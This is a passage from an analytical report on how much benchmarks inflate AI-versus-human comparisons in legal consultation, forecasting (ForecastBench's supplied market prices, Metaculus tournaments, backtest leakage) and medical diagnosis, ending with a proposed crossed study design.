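Zhang and colleagues take the score of 0.562 as a sign that models are far from reliable at legal consultation. They may be right, but the score is hard to interpret without a comparison. It doesn't separate the points the model lost because of the interview from those it would have lost even with the court's version of the facts, and nobody knows how a lawyer would score with the same client, ten exchanges and the same rubrics.

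### No lawyers to compare with

These interactive tests rank only models. Human experts helped to write and check the cases, the simulated clients and the marking, but the results include no practising lawyers who interviewed the same clients. Claims that AI matches lawyers are therefore untested on getting facts from clients, but this doesn't show that the claims are inflated.

LexPilot supplies only the AI's half of the inflation formula, an average loss of 0.12 when the models had to ask for the key facts. The doctors who had to ask for findings one at a time lost a lot, and lawyers might well too if they could ask only three questions of a client who exists only as text.

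There is also reason to expect lawyers to lose less accuracy than the models. The law students in the LexPilot exercise were better than other students at knowing which facts mattered, a skill interviewers also need. But the students were recalling a case they had just read, and they weren't lawyers. The evidence that the models lose accuracy is much stronger than the evidence about how lawyers would do.

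One defence of the existing comparisons is that much legal work starts from a supplied file. A junior lawyer reviewing a lease receives the lease, and an English barrister usually receives a brief prepared by a solicitor. The tasks in Vals AI's February 2025 comparison came from law firms, which were asked for work their lawyers actually do. For a firm deciding whether to use AI to summarise contracts, the right test is to give the contract to both the AI and the lawyers.

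This is a good defence of the document tasks, but real files are often much larger than the ones in the tests. Vals AI considered a task on searching large collections of electronic records for evidence, but dropped it for lack of data. Law firms can't easily share such files because their clients' affairs are confidential. In most of the document tasks, each question came with the document or documents that held the answer, so participants didn't have to find them among several thousand. A lawyer with a real file can also notice that an attachment is missing and ask for it.

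The defence doesn't apply to people like Dana, who arrive without a file. Many of them now ask a chatbot before they ask a lawyer, if they can afford one. A comparison that includes the interview matters more to them than one based on supplied documents, and the fair human baseline might be a busy legal aid lawyer with half an hour to spare, or no lawyer.

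## How much of an AI forecaster's score comes from a human forecast in its prompt?

Dana's lawyer and the tired woman's doctor have to find facts. Someone forecasting whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June may find something more useful in the odds from people already betting on the answer. If those odds imply an 80% chance, the forecaster can just copy that number.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters (people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments), supplies a market price like this with half of its questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters. How impressive that is depends on how much the AI's forecasts improved on the market prices it was given.

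### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. A new set comes out every two weeks, now with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet or post forecasts. A program writes the dataset questions from public data, such as share prices and counts of protests. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30 days than its recent average.

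The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives a rate cut an 80% chance gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has instead shown a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On this index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

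ForecastBench's human baseline dates from July 2024, when 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200. The baseline uses each group's median forecast. Today's models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the researchers adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market scores 0.10 and the forecaster 0.08, the adjusted score is −0.02, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did. The researchers then add back an average difficulty to return the scores to the usual scale.

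For each market question, the file that ForecastBench publishes includes the platform's price from ten days before forecasts are due. On the Baseline leaderboard, models receive neither prices nor tools. On the Tournament leaderboard, which people cite for parity with humans, ForecastBench gives its own models the price. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, outside teams can prompt their models with any information they like. They may include the price, leave it out or have the model look up the latest one.

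### What copying is worth

A market price already contains other people's judgement, and a forecaster can submit it unchanged, while a blood test result still needs interpreting. The closest equivalent in the medical studies was the treating team's assessment in the Boston admission notes, but a reader still had to turn the note into a list of diagnoses.

Suppose three forecasters answer three invented questions. One copies the market price, another forecasts without seeing it, and the third starts from the price and changes it only for a good reason. The table gives their Brier scores.

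| Invented question | Price | Outcome | Copies the price | Forecasts alone | Adjusts the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut by June? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 (said 70%) | 0.01 (said 90%) |
| Minister resigns by October? | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 (said 30%) | 0.01 (said 10%) |
| Ceasefire by December? | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 (said 50%) | 0.25 (said 50%) |
| Average | | | 0.127 | 0.143 | 0.090 |

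The copier beat the forecaster who worked alone, despite knowing nothing about central banks or ceasefires. The lone forecaster understood the ceasefire better than the crowd, but lost more on the other two questions than it gained on that one. The third forecaster did best by relying on the crowd except where it was wrong.

Copying the market price is especially effective on ForecastBench because about half of its market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 3% and the event doesn't happen, a model that copies the price scores 0.0009. A cautious forecast of 20% scores 0.04, which is more than 40 times worse.

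### From 2024 to the parity report

In 2024, Karger and colleagues tested models with and without the market price in their prompts. Superforecasters scored 0.096 overall (lower is better) and the public scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the price and 0.136 without it. The whole difference came from the market questions, where the price improved its score from 0.133 to 0.107. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times. Adding news articles as well as the price didn't help.

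The scoring at that time also favoured copying. Many market questions were still open, and the researchers provisionally scored forecasts on those questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast, so a model that had copied the crowd was scored against that same crowd.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. They also found that several models copied the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. This explains how it could still lead newer models on market questions eight months after its release.

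On market questions, models that received no price improved by 0.036 Brier points a year, while the leading models on the Tournament board improved by 0.015. A supplied price gives even a weak model much of the crowd's accuracy, so it probably hides some of the progress models make on their own.

By January 2026 the gap with superforecasters had narrowed to 0.017, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the forecasting company Cassi tied as the best AI entries. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it then compares the combined forecast with the market price and has a model review the forecast if the two differ a lot. This last step improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap.

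Entries that did no research were not far behind. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the top of the leaderboard from 20 April, where a version of Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with the crowd's forecast but no search or tools. It gave a single probability for each question and scored 75.6 on market questions, compared with 80.3 for the superforecasters.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value here is the probability that two equally good forecasters would differ by at least this much by chance.

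Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often need judgement about unusual, one-off events.

AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores new entries only on dataset questions. These rankings can change, and of the four DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters in March, only one still did in April.

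The report's title includes the word "likely", and its caveats are reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024, that comparing them with today's models relies on extrapolation, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. When the human sample is small, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and they count for as much in the overall score as 521 dataset questions. In April, the confidence interval for the superforecasters' market score ran from 76.3 to 85.8.

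Some readers have left out the word "likely". In November the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench among his examples (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

### Did anyone beat the price?

A high score or parity with superforecasters doesn't show that a forecaster knew more than the market. In *The Copier Line*, which appeared in August, forum writer Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's published data and scoring code to compare 527 entries with the market price. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions, and there were about 423,000 forecasts in total. Of these entries, 442 did reliably worse than the price. None did reliably better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few among hundreds will look good by luck.

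The method matches the one ForecastBench describes, and it reproduces the published scores. For example, the superforecasters' raw Brier score on their 57 market questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, or 75.6 on the index, matching the leaderboard.

But Dominus's summary, that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, is slightly overstated. The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the prompts contained the price from ten days earlier. The newer price is more accurate (0.077 against 0.084), so a forecaster that simply copied the price in its prompt would tend to score slightly worse than the test price. The 527 entries also appear to include ForecastBench's own runs without a price, because Dominus used all the published forecast files. Many entries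 are also different set-ups of the same few models, so they aren't 527 independent attempts to beat the market.

Dominus also calculated that a forecaster who submitted the older price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index. On the Tournament leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than that. This is the more useful figure because entries on that leaderboard may use the price, and the comparison is with the price actually supplied in the question file.

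The clearest evidence of how much the market price in the prompt affects a model's score comes from ForecastBench, which runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions (Brier Index) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, no price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the supplied price exactly | 70.9 |
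| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of these models' score above chance came from the price. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it every time, so their changes made it less accurate on average.

These models can't search, so without a price they may have no information about the past several months. Part of the 17-point difference therefore comes from having recent information, not specifically from other people's judgement. A model that could read the news but not the odds would probably lose fewer points, so the 51.5 doesn't show what AI can do without a crowd forecast. ForecastBench doesn't run the outside teams' systems both with and without the price, so nobody outside those teams knows how much the price contributes to the best scores.

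Some outside entries follow the price closely. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the price. Dominus rightly treats this as resemblance, not proof of copying, because a forecaster working alone will often also say 1% when the price is 1%.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both well above the copying score. Tested alone, without the allowance for 527 tests, each beat even the newer price by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus argues that testing them this way is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is right for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human baseline from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it topped a leaderboard with hundreds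 of entries. The top entry among that many was probably somewhat lucky, and its position depended partly on the same results that Dominus then tested.

Even so, Cassi's result is a real change from the spring. In April, the best AI entry scored 75.8 on market questions, slightly below the 76.3 that the market's newer price would have scored. By August, Cassi's system scored about four points above the newer price.

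Scores from different months have to be compared in this way because the index changes over time. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although they made no new forecasts. The questions that resolved between those months were harder for the market, which raised the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back to everyone's score. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would therefore wrongly suggest that Cassi was still behind.

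### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the parity report came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work to governments, charities and businesses. Because it has a commercial reason to dispute parity, its claims about its own forecasters need more support than its claims about the benchmark, which anyone can check.

In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, Good Judgment accused some AI systems of "copying the answer key". In *Not So Fast*, published in July, it complained that the parity report didn't mention the copying and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently. The first complaint is fair, because the institute had documented GPT-4.5's copying nine months earlier. Dominus's analysis, which came four weeks after *Not So Fast*, partly addresses the second. A system that only repeated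 the supplied price would have scored about 71, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Good Judgment also objects that the human baseline is two years old, that its superforecasters worked mostly alone with little chance to update their forecasts, and that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The last objection weakens the institute's argument that market questions test judgement about novel events. But it doesn't help show that the AI's lead comes from copying, since a model with good data could answer such questions without a market price.

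Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the institute's surveys who had a different worry. Because many AI systems enter every two weeks, the participant expected one to pass the human score eventually "by chance". The anonymous entries and the 17 systems on the preliminary board make this a serious concern, but one lucky entry wouldn't explain why so many systems have moved up together.

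Good Judgment's best example of dependence on the market comes from a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. The AI system matched the market and, according to its explanations, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Removing the market price from a prompt is therefore not enough to make a forecast independent if the model can search for the price.

According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. Their advantage on the Brier score was small, since they would have scored zero and a market at 92% would have scored 0.0064. If the Federal Reserve had held rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible.

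### The superforecasters had the price too

The superforecasters' question set included the market price for all 90 market questions, and Dominus found that the forecasters used these prices. One wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right", and another described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. So Good Judgment's complaint about copying also applies, to some extent, to its own superforecasters.

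The price still inflated the models' standing if they gained more from it than the superforecasters did. ForecastBench's own models gained about 16 points. The superforecasters gained less than that if they would have scored more than about 60 without the price. They probably would have, since they scored 63.9 in April on dataset questions, which have no price. But those are different questions, and nobody has asked superforecasters to answer the market questions without the price.

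Using a price well is also a skill, as the forecaster who adjusted it in the invented example shows. A forecaster has to know when the crowd is wrong, and most models don't. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a group that develops forecasting systems, measures how much adding a forecast to the market price improves predictions of outcomes. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the group's own models scored about 0.001, where zero means no improvement, and the superforecasters scored about 0.09. Newer models did no better than older ones on this measure.

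The comparison rests on one round of human forecasts on 56 market questions, so the size of the superforecasters' advantage is very uncertain. Part of it may also come from fresher news. The paper gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on nearly the same ones, probably because the paper used an older price and Dominus a newer one. If so, the superforecasters beat the older price, which they saw, by about 0.044 and the newer price, from ten days later, by only 0.017. More than half of their lead over the older price would then come from information that the newer price also reflected.

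The paper's result for ForecastBench's own models doesn't necessarily extend to systems built for forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, combined the system's forecasts with the market price. On ForecastBench's market questions, the best mix gave the system 87% of the weight, with an interval of 42% to 100%, and the price added nothing useful. On a separate set of questions from heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system. But a mix that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained useful information that the price didn't reflect.

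Dataset questions provide the strongest evidence against the claim that AI systems copy human forecasts, because these questions come with no crowd forecast and AI systems caught up with superforecasters on them first. ForecastBench does supply the current value of whatever the question is about, such as the latest inflation figure, but this is not a forecast, and supplying it made no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in 2024. Much of the remaining work is looking up a long series of past values and calculating how often it rises or falls, which a program can do for 250 questions in a few minutes. Good Judgment says that its clients rarely ask for this kind of forecast, and that for something like next month's temperature in a city they would use a weather model.

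## How do AI and human forecasters compare when each finds its own evidence?

When AI systems and professional forecasters each do their own research, they are now about equally accurate, at least on the short-term questions in Metaculus's live tournaments. Researchers have claimed similar results since 2024, but several early claims came from tests on past questions, where a search can turn up the answer.

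### How an AI forecaster does its research

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that many later ones resemble. A language model first writes search queries. Searching only for the question itself tends to miss relevant information, so the model also splits it into smaller questions and searches for those. For an election, a direct search finds polls, while the smaller questions lead to articles about campaign finances and the economy.

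The program sends these queries to two news services. A cheaper model reads the title and first 250 words of each article, discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and summarises the rest, focusing on what bears on the question. The forecasting model then receives the 15 most relevant summaries. It lists reasons for and against the event, weighs them, and checks its estimate against base rates. The system makes six forecasts this way, drops the extremes, and averages the rest.

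Halawi's system didn't search again after reading the articles. According to *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of these systems, the model in the AIA Forecaster chooses each search after seeing the results of the last one. Another model compares several forecasts and runs more searches where they disagree.

The systems now also use sources other than news articles. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. But the systems still can't open some web pages that people can read easily.

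### Supplied news and self-directed searches

Some forecasting benchmarks give every model the same evidence instead of having each search for its own. Prophet Arena, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, supplies identical news and market data, according to accelxr. Like a curated vignette, this setup allows a fair comparison of the models' judgement, but it can't show which models would have found the news themselves.

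Halawi and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without their news search. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.206 without the search and 0.186 with it. The human crowd scored 0.149, so searching closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd.

Search made a much larger difference for the AIA Forecaster on a set of live market questions. According to accelxr, it scored 0.361 without search, which is worse than always answering 50%, and 0.100 with it. How much search helps probably depends on how much of the answer is in recent news.

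In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) supplied the news themselves. They gave four models 150 past questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, first with no news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models' yes-or-no answers.

| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
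| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 63.7% | 62.2% |

News made almost no difference overall. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, improved from 62.7% to 66.0% with news, while the other three got worse on average. Each field had only 25 questions, so the differences between fields may be partly due to chance.

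The models' explanations show how news can make forecasts worse. One question asked whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. A model correctly said no without news, then switched to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Another question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to match. A system that could search again might have noticed the mix-up.

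People overreact to headlines too. Good Judgment says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment chose this example, so it doesn't show how often superforecasters resist such swings.

The choice of search service seems to matter less than having a good model. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven forecasting programs that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but searched in different ways. The programs using the best two services, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and AskNews, scored 3.5 and 3.2 points, on a scale where the average participant scores zero. The AskNews program was clearly better than only three of the others, and its lead over a version that did no research could have been chance. More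 reasoning made a bigger difference. With AskNews, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 on a standard reasoning setting and 11.3 on a high one.

None of these experiments gave human forecasters the same articles, so they provide only the AI's half of the inflation formula. Some comparisons supply evidence to the AI but leave humans to find their own. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, gave twelve models short summaries of 30 news articles per question and compared them with professional forecasters paid by Metaculus. The models did significantly worse. The study compares S(c, A) with S(H, H), so it can't show whether the models would have done better or worse with their own searches.

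### When the answer leaks into the test

Researchers often test forecasters on events that have already happened, so that they don't have to wait for the outcomes. In these backtests, they try to limit the forecaster to information from before the event. Leakage occurs when a forecaster gets information that would not have been available when the forecast was due, and it can make a backtested system look much better than it is.

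Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how easily date-limited searches return later information. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. This can happen because publishers update pages without changing the date, and because sidebars and comments show current news.

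Even an article published before the forecast date can leak information about later events, because it was selected by today's search engine. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 features the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had reason to look up before the pandemic. That result would give a forecaster a hint that the institute would soon become important.

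The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to "no". A model can infer this from the date of the backtest, without any information about her health.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had this kind of problem, as did at least 10% of those in another dataset. Questions that a model writes from old news articles are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

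Models may also have been trained on later information than their developers state. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff and reported no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was in November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

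Removing the suspicious articles is only a partial fix, because it can make the test easier than the real task. Suppose a newspaper reported that a minister was expected to stay, then updated the article to say she had resigned. A filter that deletes the article also deletes the misleading early report, which a forecaster at the time would have read.

Leakage isn't always large, though. Lu collected the news for 130 questions on the day each one opened, so no later information could leak in. The models did about as well on these as on 334 questions whose news Lu collected afterwards. Lu suggests that summaries of two or three sentences may leak less than full articles. But the two sets contained different questions, so a modest leak could have gone unnoticed.

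### Which claims leakage put in doubt

Paleka and colleagues name three papers from 2024, including one by Halawi and colleagues, that suggested language models could already rival human forecasters. Leakage doesn't much threaten the main result of the Halawi paper, because its full system still did worse than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.149 (lower is better), and a leak would mean that the true gap was larger.

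The boldest of the three came from Phan and colleagues, who built a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. On 177 past Metaculus questions it scored 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. Critics suspected that its search results contained information from after the forecast date. Phan's team had filtered out articles that were obviously published later, but Paleka and colleagues consider such filters imperfect for the reasons above. Halawi reported that the bot did not beat the crowd on a different set of questions. Even on the original questions, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, without a final statistical correction to its probabilities.

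*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) reported that a small group of cooperating AI agents matched human forecasters, and it drew similar objections about leakage. The third paper that Paleka and colleagues name, by Schoenegger and colleagues, combined twelve models and found them about as accurate as a human crowd. Lu objects that this paper used only about 30 questions.

The AIA Forecaster's developers dealt with the problem more directly. They claimed parity with superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions, but estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of their search results. They then ran the live test on which the system scored 0.100 with search, using 64 market questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew. They acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

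Even a perfect date filter on searches can't remove what a model learned in training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers list the kinds of leakage their tests still allow. A live test avoids the problem because the answers don't exist yet.

### Live tournaments

Metaculus has run live tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots, since 2024. In most of them, a team of about ten professional forecasters (Metaculus calls them Pros) answered some of the same questions. The spring 2026 tournament had 99 shared questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

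Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't put a bot in the team. It then combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and compared the two teams. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the score is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the bots give an event a 79% chance, the Pros give it 80%, and it happens, the score is about −1.25. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average into this form.

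| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Equivalent to the bots giving this probability when the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer result on 1 December. The Pros' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 season, so both were ties within a margin of error. For the summer, the p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of roughly six points either way. A modest lead for either side is still possible, but a gap as large as the one in spring 2025 is not.

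The individual results are less favourable to AI. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer only four did, though Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining bots into a team helps more when they have different weaknesses, but the team has to be small. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08 against the Pros.

Systems that do more elaborate research also now outperform simple ones. Metaculus's own bots run a search, read a summary of the news and answer one standard prompt. The best of them came second of 96 in spring 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, uses several search services and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, according to its maker. Research may not explain the whole change, because many of the top bots also used newer models than Metaculus did.

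AI systems have done well in contests open to everyone, too. Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, bots held first place and five of the top ten. De Neufville compares these placings to "exhibition results", because a leaderboard isn't a controlled comparison between humans and AI. Alexander includes the cup among his evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans, but the Pro tournaments support "equals" better than "beats".

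Some developers cite their profits instead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a claim Alexander believes. But developers whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it, so such stories are weak evidence of how well a typical system performs.

### How the human forecasters worked

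The Pros had three days for each question. They could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes before the question closed and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

This timing gave each side an advantage. The Pros had longer to think and could learn from one another, while the bots had the latest news. A Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't return would have missed that news. Pros could update until the question closed, but Metaculus doesn't report how often they did. An experiment that recorded both sides' forecasts at the same moment, with the same news available, would show how much the timing matters.

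The Pros could probably also use AI. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did, the tournaments compared AI working alone with people helped by AI. A tie would then be more impressive for the AI, and it would be less clear how well people forecast without AI.

According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked mostly alone and had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. An average of about eight answered each question, whereas even a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 and has colleagues challenge the forecast. The company cites randomised trials from its own research programme in which teams of forecasters beat individuals.

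These are good reasons to think that ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do, but weaker reasons to think that AI is still far behind. Metaculus gives its Pros time, other forecasters to work with and fresh questions, which are most of the things Good Judgment says were missing, yet the Pros' lead has almost disappeared. In July, Good Judgment supported its case by noting that Metaculus's Pros had won every quarterly comparison "by a large margin". That was true of the seasons published by then, but Metaculus's spring results, published in September, showed a small and uncertain lead.

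Metaculus's Pros and Good Judgment's superforecasters are different groups, however, and the Metaculus questions are all short-term. On questions that stay open for a year, either a team that keeps discussing and updating or a bot that checks the news every hour might have a larger advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous public contest in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers propose the questions.

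### What forecasting tests still leave out

Metaculus's tournaments come close to an end-to-end comparison, but they still supply the question and usually other information too. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a paragraph of background and the exact rules for deciding the outcome. In Halawi and colleagues' data, a question on whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May 2023 came with a note that the company had its launch licence and had called off an attempt because of a frozen valve, facts that a forecaster would otherwise have needed a few minutes to find.

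Choosing the question is often harder than answering it. A company worried about a war may need to ask about shipping insurance, port closures or the price of one metal, and a precise forecast on the wrong question is of little use. Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI wrote questions that relied on data that didn't exist, had ambiguous rules for deciding the outcome, or missed the political context. It gives no scores or human comparison for these trials, and it says it uses AI to help generate questions in its own work. So AI can evidently do part of this job, but nobody has measured how well it does this compared with people.

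ForecastBench has also used only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add questions about ranges of values. Alexander would like tests of conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are closer to what decision-makers want to know, but they are harder to score because only one election result happens.

No test yet requires a forecaster to obtain unpublished information. To predict whether a factory will close, a person could call a union official, ask a supplier whether orders have fallen, or drive past and count the cars. A Metaculus Pro could do this, but with three days per question and 99 questions in a season, few would have time. The current results therefore compare how well people and AI find and judge public information.

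## How should a comparison that includes information gathering be designed?

Most of the studies so far tested their participants either on supplied information or on information they gathered themselves. Measuring inflation requires testing them both ways on the same cases. It also helps to have the AI and the experts each judge the information the other gathered. This crossed design can show whether an AI lost to the experts because it asked the wrong questions or because it misread the answers.

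### Six scores from one set of cases

Suppose a hospital wants to compare an AI with its doctors on the same patients. The AI and a doctor separately interview each patient and order tests. Someone who makes none of the diagnoses then writes a curated vignette from everything in the patient's file except the diagnosis. The AI diagnoses each patient from the information it gathered, from what the doctor gathered and from the vignette. Doctors diagnose from the same three sources, which gives six scores.

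The table uses the invented numbers from the example of the tired patient, in which the AI obtains the decisive finding in 60% of cases and the expert in 90%. As before, S(g, d) is the accuracy of judge d when using information gathered by g.

| Who gathered the information | AI judges | Expert judges | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vignette's writer | S(c, A) = 0.90 | S(c, H) = 0.75 | 15 |
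| The AI | S(A, A) = 0.66 | S(A, H) = 0.59 | 7 |
| The expert | S(H, A) = 0.84 | S(H, H) = 0.71 | 13 |

The top row gives the claimed gap of 15 points. The end-to-end gap is S(A, A) − S(H, H), or −5 points, so inflation is 20 points. A study meant only to measure inflation can leave out S(A, H) and S(H, A).

Those two scores explain why the AI lost. Replacing the expert's information with the AI's lowers accuracy by 18 points when the AI judges and by 12 when the expert does, an average of 15. Replacing the expert's judgement with the AI's raises accuracy by 13 points on the expert's information and by 7 on the AI's, an average of 10. The average loss exceeds the average gain by 5 points, which is the AI's deficit. Because this AI judges better than the expert but gathers information less well, the hospital would do best to have it judge the information the doctors gathered, although the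 end-to-end scores alone would have suggested leaving the AI out.

Google's text-chat study measured S(H, A) by having AMIE diagnose from the doctors' interviews, but none of the comparisons described so far has all six scores.

A model can diagnose the same patient three times in separate sessions, but a doctor would remember the case, so each patient requires three doctors. One interviews and diagnoses the patient, another reads the AI's interview, and another reads the vignette. Doctors should rotate through these roles so that the best one doesn't end up reading all the vignettes. For at least some patients, a fourth doctor should also read the first doctor's notes. If this reader does much worse than the interviewer, the notes left out some of what the interviewer learned, and the AI reading them lacked that information too.

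### When two people investigate the same patient

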